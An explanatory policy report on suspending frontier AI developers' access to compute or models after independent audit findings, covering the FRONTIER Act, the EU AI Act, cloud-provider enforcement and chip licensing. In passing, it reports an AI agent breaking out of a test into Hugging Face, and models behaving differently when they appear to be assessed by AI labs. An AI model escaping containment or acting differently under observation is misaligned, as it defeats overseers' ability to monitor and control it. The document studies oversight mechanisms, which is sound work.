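# Suspending access to AI compute or models on the findings of an independent auditor

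## How an audit could lead to a suspension

An audit-based suspension is a rule for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. If an independent auditor finds that a developer is breaking its safety obligations, or can no longer check whether it is, access to compute or to the model stops until the developer resolves the matter. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. Model access means the ability to use a model, whether from inside the company, through a paid service, or by holding the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the end of 2026, the rule exists mainly in bills and proposals, and there are few real cases.

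Auditing AI developers was proposed before suspending access was. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, because outsiders had no good way to check developers' claims about their systems. It acknowledged in a footnote that checking claims would not be enough, and that governments and standards bodies would also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Suspension is one fairly blunt way to do that, since it penalizes a bad audit.

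Interest rose in 2026 for several reasons. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out in detail what audits of frontier developers should cover. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that combines independent audits with a power to suspend models. Trahan's office cited the breakout as an argument for the bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a push in August to add rules on containing models. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that they had. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with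 frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), a Scientific American article from that month, pointed out that this would rely heavily on a field with no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

### What there is to suspend

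A developer starts training with a network whose weights are close to random. It feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch its software adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the data a little better. This runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including all of these stages, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

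Developers can start using a model internally well before they release it. Staff have it write code, run experiments and help test or build its successor. Some models may never be released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note that a developer might deploy a dangerous system only internally, in which case outsiders would learn little about it by testing the public product.

Developers usually release a model as a paid service. The model stays on chips that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests. Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

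All of these stages need compute. A training run takes one very large block of it. Using a model (engineers call this inference) takes a small amount for every answer, which adds up quickly when a company has millions of customers or sets thousands of copies to work on its own research. Few companies have enough compute for frontier work, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which also lists the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. Compute is an attractive thing to cut off because it is concentrated in a few companies and outsiders may be able to check its use.

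It also means that an order to "suspend the model" must specify which activities have to stop. Halting a training run doesn't affect customers using last year's model, and shutting down the public service doesn't stop the developer's own researchers from using the same model in-house. The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with this in mind, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists development, deployment and internal use separately as things the government could suspend or restrict.

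### The six steps

The process starts with a standard, followed by an audit against it, a result, a decision, a suspension and a review. Suppose, for example, that a developer has promised in its published safety framework to keep the weights of its strongest model on servers that only thirty named employees can access.

That promise is the standard for the audit, and because developers write most such standards themselves, a company that promises little can pass every audit. The usual remedy is to set minimum requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would write and publish their own frameworks, but the Commerce Department would set the minimum those frameworks must meet. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants minimum federal standards that define what counts as adequate (ARI 2026).

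The next step is the audit. An auditor is a party independent of the developer that uses non-public information to check the developer's systems or practices against a stated standard. In the hypothetical case, the auditor reads the server logs, interviews the administrators and counts the accounts that can access the weights.

An audit reaches a conclusion about whether a company's statements are accurate or its conduct meets a set standard. People often use the word for any outside test of an AI model, which is too loose for this subject. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Testing whether a model can write working malware is an evaluation, and the developer can do it alone. An audit may draw on many evaluations. In an inspection, an official with a legal right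 of entry examines premises, equipment or records, as happens at factories and nuclear sites. An inspection can supply evidence for an audit, but a private auditor hired by the developer has only the right of entry that the contract or a statute provides.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they regard the top two levels as not yet feasible. For now, a suspension based on audits would have to rely on findings that cannot rule out such deception.

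The auditor then reports its findings, for example that it found 140 accounts with access in the logs instead of 30. A finding that stays with the company's management cannot lead to a suspension. The FRONTIER Act has two channels for getting findings to the government. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit and send a redacted report to the Commerce Department and the Attorney General. The very largest would also retain a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment. If the verifier judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

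In most designs, a regulator then decides whether to suspend access. An auditor can establish that 140 people have access to the weights, but weighing that fact against the needs of hospitals whose software runs on the model is a public decision, which a public official should make. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic's own draft bill, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, would have the department ask a federal judge. A contract could also remove most of the discretion, for instance by obliging a cloud company to withdraw capacity when it receives a specified kind of report. Whether or not anyone has discretion, the trigger is the condition, fixed in advance, that starts a suspension or a decision on one.

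Whoever controls access carries out the suspension. The developer can disable the model for its staff or its customers. A compute provider (a cloud company or the owner of a data centre) can cut off access to the chips. Customers have no say at this point and must switch to another model or stop whatever depended on the suspended one.

Proposals refer to suspension, restriction and revocation, which are easy to confuse. A suspension is temporary and ends once the developer meets stated conditions. A restriction lets the model keep running, but with fewer users, fewer functions or a cap on compute. A revocation is permanent. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless a new finding supports renewal. The Act would apply revocation only to verifiers, who would lose their licences if, among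 other things, they stopped being independent of the AI industry.

The last step is the review. In the example, the developer closes the surplus accounts, an auditor checks that they are closed, and the regulator restores access, which is called reinstatement. The FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the conditions for lifting it, and would require the Secretary to lift it once the developer has met them or the risk has passed. If nobody is responsible for checking, or the conditions are vague, a suspension can become a revocation without anyone deciding that it should.

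### Three results that might start a suspension

The finding about the 140 accounts is one of non-compliance, which means the auditor concluded from evidence that the developer did not meet a stated requirement. This is the easy case, although a regulator would still have to decide how serious the breach was and whether a suspension would help.

If the servers in the example had never recorded who opened the weights, the auditor could not tell whether thirty people or three hundred had access, even if the company hid nothing and its staff answered every question. The finding would be an inability to verify, meaning that the evidence does not allow a judgement either way. With AI models, this can happen even when the records are perfect. Krywko describes how researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models behaved somewhat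 differently depending on the apparent user, and answered people from AI labs more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an auditor with full cooperation may still not know whether a model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does under test.

If the company has the logs but refuses to hand them over, or hands them over a month late with half the columns missing, it is obstructing the audit. Obstruction is an act by the audited company, or by someone with power over it, that denies, delays or narrows access to which the auditor is entitled. It is not always easy to distinguish from honest inability. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that an auditor with a million documents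 gets no further than one with none. A company could hand over too many documents on purpose or because it is disorganised, and the auditor may be unable to tell which.

Most of the difficulty in the proposal is deciding when missing evidence should justify a suspension. If only findings of non-compliance can trigger one, a developer benefits from keeping no logs. But treating every gap in the evidence as a breach would punish developers for the immaturity of the science, and at current levels of assurance every developer might be in breach.

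None of the three results would be enough for a suspension under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that fails its compliance audit would face penalties but keep its model. Inability to verify is an even weaker basis for using the power, because an auditor who cannot see what is going on is poorly placed to judge whether a danger is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is near. ARI goes further in its published principles and asks for a defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases, including violations of clear standards.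 Such a procedure would come closer to allowing a suspension when an audit finds non-compliance, at least for released models.

### Four things that look similar

A company's own pause can have the same effect on the chips as a suspension, but the company controls it. A company that paused on its own evidence can also decide for itself when to restart, and no outsider has the power to prevent it. Amodei's September proposal is a borderline case because it would add embedded assessors, outside examiners who work inside the company with some of an employee's access and can publish what they find. They could reveal that a promised slowdown had not happened, which would be useful, but they could not stop the training.

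Refusing a licence before release also keeps a model from customers, and may well involve an audit. The essay *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* describes a process in which a model with a strong safety case is cleared for release, while one with a weak case is delayed until the developer can show that it manages the risk. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act of November 2026, would give the reviewing role to the National Security Agency, with 30 days for the review and a possible 30 more. President Trump's executive order of June 2 instead set up a voluntary framework that expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Licensing keeps a model unavailable until somebody approves it, whereas a suspension requires somebody to find a reason to stop a model that people already depend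 on.

A developer that is fined can keep operating. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking its audit and transparency duties is up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million. The bill's top tier of developers starts at $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company of that size could decide to pay the fine and continue, which a suspension would not allow.

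Governments can also order a model offline without an audit. In June 2026 the US government did this to an Anthropic model under export-control law, with no formal process, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would write a similar power into law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to tell the Department of Homeland Security about certain incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. No independent auditor would have to establish what happened first, so the department could act faster than an audit would allow, on facts that come largely from the company itself.

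## What can be cut off, and who can do it

A regulator can rarely carry out a suspension alone. It usually has to tell a chip maker, a cloud company or the developer to stop something, depending on what it wants cut off. The six main things it can cut off range from the supply of chips to the service that a single customer receives.

### From the chip factory to the customer

The earliest place to intervene is the delivery of new chips. The seller can hold back a shipment, and a government can forbid it. Supply is concentrated enough for this to work, since TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and finds that export controls are the furthest advanced of those that enforce anything. But export controls apply to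 buyers abroad, so the US government can't use them to stop a delivery to a developer in Texas. Stopping deliveries also takes effect slowly, because the developer can go on training and serving customers with the chips it already has. Deliveries can resume later, though the seller may have sold the missed batch to someone else. The seller loses revenue in the meantime, and if the chips were meant for a shared data centre, its other tenants have to wait too. Stopping deliveries is a poor response to a finding about a model that is running today, but it might put pressure on a developer that ignores an order for a year.

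Cutting off rented capacity is much faster. Many developers rent chips from a compute provider, which can lock an account through the software it uses to manage its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) rates this as highly feasible and notes that providers already do it widely. The provider can unlock the account just as quickly if it has kept the developer's data and has not rented the chips to someone else. But if the developer trains its new model and serves its old one from the same account, locking the account stops the training and also cuts off the old model's customers. The provider may hesitate because it could lose one of its largest customers or harm a company it has a partnership with.

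A single training run is a narrower target. The developer can halt it within minutes and later resume from the last saved copy of the weights, so it loses little work. Idle chips are expensive and the developer may lose its lead during the delay, but no customer loses a service. A provider can also refuse to supply chips for a run, or withdraw them after it starts if it knows which chips the run is using. The United Nations brief describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and providers check the notification before they grant access. Confirming that a run has stopped is harder than ordering it to stop, because the developer will want to use the freed chips for something else. An outsider then has to establish that the new job is not the old run under another name.

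Outsiders have the least control over a developer's internal use of its model. The developer decides which staff and automated processes can use the model. It can withdraw or restore their permissions in minutes, but the weights stay on its servers and an administrator could start another copy. A provider that hosts the model may see that its chips are answering requests without knowing who sent them. To check compliance, somebody would need to read the internal logs or work on the premises, as the embedded assessors in Amodei's proposal would. The suspension mostly affects the developer's own researchers, but some of them may need the model to find out what is wrong with it. An order would probably have to let a small group keep access for testing, because otherwise the developer could not produce the evidence it needs for reinstatement.

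Suspending a model before its public release only delays it, so the developer loses sales but customers do not lose a service they already use. After releasing the model as a paid service, the developer can still switch it off for everyone, as the government's order against an Anthropic model in June 2026 required. Any cloud companies that sell the model must also disable their copies. Switching it back on is easy, but by then some customers will have moved to a competitor, and those who could not move will have gone without the service.

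The narrowest measure is to close the accounts of particular customers. The developer or a cloud company can close them immediately and reopen them just as easily, and the harm is limited to those customers and the people who rely on them. This measure is appropriate when an auditor finds that a developer is selling a hacking tool to buyers it had promised to exclude. It does not help when a model is dangerous no matter who uses it.

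The developer can cut off access most precisely, because it knows which model is running and who is using it, but it is also the company under audit. Chip makers and cloud companies are more independent, but most of their options affect a whole shipment or account. Much of the research on enforcement is about giving these outsiders better information, or a switch that the developer cannot override.

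### What a cloud company can see

In 2023, researchers and Microsoft were already discussing whether compute providers should verify the identity of customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* made such checks part of a wider scheme that gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect data centres and weights against theft. As record keepers, they store information on who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and compare what customers claim with what the records show. As enforcers, they limit or withdraw compute when a customer breaks the rules. The paper compares this with air travel, where governments require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in some cases.

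Heim and colleagues treat the last two roles as separate. A provider might withdraw compute because of information from a law-enforcement agency, and a violation the provider found itself might lead to a fine instead. An auditor's finding would fit easily into this scheme as another outside reason to act.

Providers already collect a good deal of information for billing and maintenance. They know who pays, which chips the customer has reserved and for how long, how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them. Some also record how busy each chip is. From this a provider can often tell what kind of work the chips are doing, such as training a model or answering users' requests. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside.

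A provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use, and the share of top speed that such work usually reaches. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the FRONTIER Act uses, would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips for 90 days. Few customers rent that much computing, so a provider would not have many to watch.

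It is less clear how well this works against a customer who tries to conceal their work. In one set of experiments, software recognised AI workloads from such records with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues note that researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves under controlled conditions, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A developer could also split a run between several providers so that none sees all of it. Two years later, Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

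Providers do not normally see a customer's code, data or model, so they could not tell whether a developer had run the safety tests it promised. In the example of the 140 accounts with access to the weights, the providers' billing records would look normal. Heim and colleagues therefore thought that providers could feasibly cut off an account, but could not yet cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They hoped that confidential computing would eventually help. Its hardware features protect a program from everyone outside it, including the owner of the machine, while letting the customer prove selected facts about what ran. In April 2026, Ansari still judged that confidential computing needed more research before regulators could rely on it for frontier training.

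### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The case shows how a cloud company can investigate a customer and cut off services without reading the customer's files, although this customer was not a frontier developer and the decision did not rest on an independent audit.

On 6 August, *The Guardian* had reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had covered the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He wrote that the company had never opened the ministry's content.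 It still found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region would not be affected. He based the decision on the terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. He did not state any conditions for restoring the services, which makes this closer to a partial revocation than to a suspension.

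There was also an outside review, but its part in the decision is unclear. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*, which draws on the Associated Press, describes the review that led to the cut-off as internal. It adds that a second, outside review of the company's contracts was still under way, so Microsoft acted before that review had finished.

The cut-off came on 25 September, fifty days after the article. Disabling a subscription is quick, so Microsoft presumably spent most of that time establishing the facts and deciding what to do. It needed help with the facts because, as Smith acknowledged, its privacy commitments kept it from accessing information that the newspaper's sources had. An auditor with a contractual right to see such information could provide that help. But an auditor could not have stopped the unit from moving its data to another provider, as it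 may have done. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to *The Guardian*'s report, as reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment.

### Knowing who the customer is

If one provider suspends a developer, the others need to recognise that developer even if it uses another name. Banks have similar duties to identify their customers, usually called "know your customer" rules. The US began to apply them to compute in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. The power to cut customers off was narrow and did not cover domestic developers. As Heim and colleagues explain, it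 covered foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, and gave nobody explicit authority to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users. The arrangement needs a US licence above a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that this threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s,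 which is a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed, which can require a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is unusual, because export controls normally apply when goods are shipped. The rule does not work quickly, though, because companies already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

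Under the rule, if a data centre refuses to supply customer information, or cannot, the chip supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before proceeding. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, advising suppliers that the rule presumes they know of a prohibited use if the data centre withholds the information.

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how safely it trains its models, so none of this is an audit-based suspension. But an audit-based scheme would need the same checks on customers and their owners, because a suspended developer could otherwise rent compute through a subsidiary. It would also need those checks inside the US, where most of the developers covered by the FRONTIER Act presumably operate.

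### Licences that run out

Cloud companies can only cut off chips they control. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the cutoff into the chip itself, as a licence that lapses unless somebody renews it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computing.

In a typical design, the chip generates a random number and its operator sends it to a licensing authority. If the authority agrees to renew the licence, it signs the number with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a matching key built into its circuits, then counts down its allowance as it works. Because each request contains a new random number, the operator cannot reuse an old licence. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari describes one version in which it drops to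 1 per cent of normal performance.

Sending the chip a command to stop would not be reliable, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking a licence renewal, by contrast, only brings the shutdown closer. The same paper links licences to audits. A developer would receive a licence for very large training runs after passing some type of audit, and the authority could refuse to renew it if the developer later broke a regulation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give that decision to governments or international bodies and calls the mechanism a pause button.

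The length of the licence determines how quickly a suspension takes effect. If a chip has a month's allowance left when the auditor reports, the developer may have another month of computing. Daily licences would shorten that delay, but a fault at the licensing authority could then stop thousands of chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Someone also has to hold the key that signs the licences, and Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets another country disable their chips. Requiring several parties to agree would spread the power, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

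Owners would also try to tamper with the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an owner would have to defeat a large number of them. By Ansari's account, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the area of an H100. The main obstacle is time. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On that estimate, even if chip makers started at the end of 2026, the switches would not be widely deployed until between 2032 and 2034. The experts behind the United Nations brief gave an even wider range of estimates, from two years to never, for hardware that rival states could use to check on each other.

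Companies have made more progress on locating chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, which developers have demonstrated on H100s. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay is used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters.

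A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require something similar for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would let officials locate a chip but not turn it off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft postponed measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans a bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would verify its licence before connecting.

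The chip industry has not been a very good guide to what is possible. A trade association that includes Nvidia called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026, while Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Eastland reports that Nvidia will now require customers outside the US that rent out AI chips to install software that can track the chips. Locating a chip is still much easier than making it stop working for an owner who is trying to break it open, so the new requirement is weak evidence of how soon licences could be ready.

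### Three hard cases

When a developer owns its data centres, the compute provider and the audited company are the same. Heim and colleagues foresaw this and argued that a company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. Their approach would give the company a provider's duties, but it would still be keeping and checking records on itself and cutting off its own access. Google is an extreme example, since it develops frontier models, runs a cloud business and designs its own chips.

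An outside body would have to order the company to stop and then check that it had. Ansari considers physical inspections usable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Electricity meters could show that a data centre had shut down completely, because the drop in power use is hard to hide. But a meter cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, so it would not show whether a company had replaced a forbidden run with permitted work. Until chips carry licences, suspending such a developer depends on its obedience, backed by inspectors and whatever penalties the law provides.

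**If a model's weights are already public**, the developer can remove the download from its website, and cloud companies that offer the model by name can stop offering it, but anyone who has a copy can continue to run it. If they run it on rented chips, the provider can see that they are using a model but normally cannot tell which one. Chip licences would not solve this either, because the designs described above count how much computing a chip does, and running a copy needs far less than training the model did. A suspension could still stop the developer from training or publishing a successor. But it comes too late for the published model, so an audit has to take place before the weights are released for its result to matter.

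Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records and a bank uses it to screen payments for fraud. The developer can switch the model off in minutes, but the hospital may need weeks to choose another one, adapt its software and test the results. If the hospital bought the software from another company, it may not even know that it depends on the model. Heim and colleagues worried that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide. A sudden suspension could do the same damage, although a regulator has the chance to prepare for it.

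The developer can exempt such customers or give them time to switch, but a cloud company that sees only busy chips cannot, because it has no way to separate the hospital's requests from everyone else's. A regulator that wanted to protect these customers would therefore depend on the developer's cooperation, and the developer would know that the regulator is reluctant to cut off the compute instead. A model with enough important customers could become quite hard to suspend. Regulators could reduce this problem in advance by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a tested alternative, and developers to keep an up-to-date list of critical users.

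Who should lose access also depends on what the auditor found. If too many of the developer's employees can reach the weights, disconnecting the hospital does not make the weights safer, so its service could continue while the developer closes the extra accounts. If the model has started to get drug doses wrong, the hospital should be among the first to lose access, even if its staff have to go back to writing summaries by hand.

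## What present laws and proposals allow

Of the laws already in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to allowing suspension based on an audit. It lets the European Commission examine a model and ask the developer to withdraw it, although the Commission can ask for withdrawal without examining the model first. US states have so far focused on making developers disclose more. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let the federal government suspend a model.

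### The EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. An amending law took effect in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the articles on evaluating and withdrawing models.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, carries out the examination. It can start by requesting documents under the Commission's *Article 91*. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm across the EU), especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint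 independent experts to do the evaluation and may request technical access to the model, including its source code. Because the Commission picks these experts, they have less reason to please the developer than auditors who hope the developer will rehire them.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can make three kinds of request to a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to comply with duties such as keeping technical documentation, to take measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about it, and to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

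Only the request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation. The Commission could ask for a withdrawal with or without one, and a damning evaluation does not oblige it to ask for anything. In practice it would presumably want good evidence before taking a popular model off the market, and an evaluation is the obvious way to get it.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses a Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to a developer that denies access for an evaluation, and every formal request for access must mention the fines. However, the Act has no rule that removes a model from the market for obstruction alone.

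Many cases would probably end before a withdrawal. The AI Office may open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests any measure. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Article 93 also sets no time limit on a restriction and no conditions for ending it. The Commission would have to add both to impose a suspension rather than an open-ended withdrawal. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its availability on the market, so a developer that used a dangerous model only on its own premises would have nothing to withdraw. The Commission might still be able to ask for measures to reduce the risk.

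### State laws in the US

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes all three as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. By transparency he means that developers disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and report serious safety incidents. The essay presents a government power to block a model as a step beyond these laws, which suggests that none of them grants that power.

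The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Developers had to begin registering in November 2026.

These laws include no power to suspend, but they require developers to publish a framework that an auditor can check them against. A developer may have more than one framework, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if it needs to, file one document for the law and use another "for real". An audit against the legal document could then find no violation even if the company had broken a promise that appears only in the other one.

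Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost some legal protection, but customers could have kept using the model. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could have made audits more trustworthy, but the bill attached no consequence to an unfavourable audit.

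Whether states can add their own suspension power depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. The ban would also cover any state rule that made an audit or certificate a condition of developing or releasing a model, so a state could not easily create its own audit-based suspension power.

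### The FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, a compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, and a licensed verifier judges whether that framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. In the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a much harder judgement than counting accounts, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

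The developer chooses and pays its compliance auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and describes any material deviations. The US Attorney General can sue for the daily fines and for an injunction, a court order to comply.

In the example of the 140 accounts, a judge could use an injunction to make the developer close the surplus ones. The bill does not provide for the judge to take the model offline until that happens, but it does not clearly rule this out either. If a court read the injunction power broadly enough to allow this, a finding of non-compliance could lead to a suspension without any imminent catastrophe. The sponsors do not mention this possibility in their summary.

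The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will correct the problems, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether the corrections are adequate. If new information undermines an earlier clean result, the verifier has seven days to file a supplementary report, which must address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident.

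The bill's fines apply to a very large developer that fails to retain a verifier, denies it access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts. If the verifier finds the developer's corrections inadequate but sees no imminent danger, the fines do not expressly apply to a developer that replies to the verifier's recommendations on time but declines to follow them. The department may be able to close this gap, because the bill tells it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until it does, a developer that fails the verifier's assessment could suffer only some damage to its reputation from having to publish a redacted version of the report.

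If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it sends a referral asking the Secretary of Commerce to consider an emergency order. The Secretary can decline to issue one, and can also issue one without a referral, so under the bill an audit can start a suspension but is neither required for one nor enough to impose it. The order is based on the Secretary's own written finding or, at first, on a preliminary determination.

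The Secretary's order could stop all use of a model, or only its use by certain people, for certain purposes or through certain channels. It could also suspend a model only while it lacked a specified safeguard. The order would cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned versions released under a new name. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

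An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer in the suspended activity. This might include a cloud company that kept supplying chips for a suspended training run, although a court would have to decide. If the court agreed, the Secretary could stop the supply of compute without a separate power over cloud companies.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the audit rules. Over a 90-day order, one continuing violation could cost $900 million. People who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years, which might deter executives who would treat a financial penalty as a business expense.

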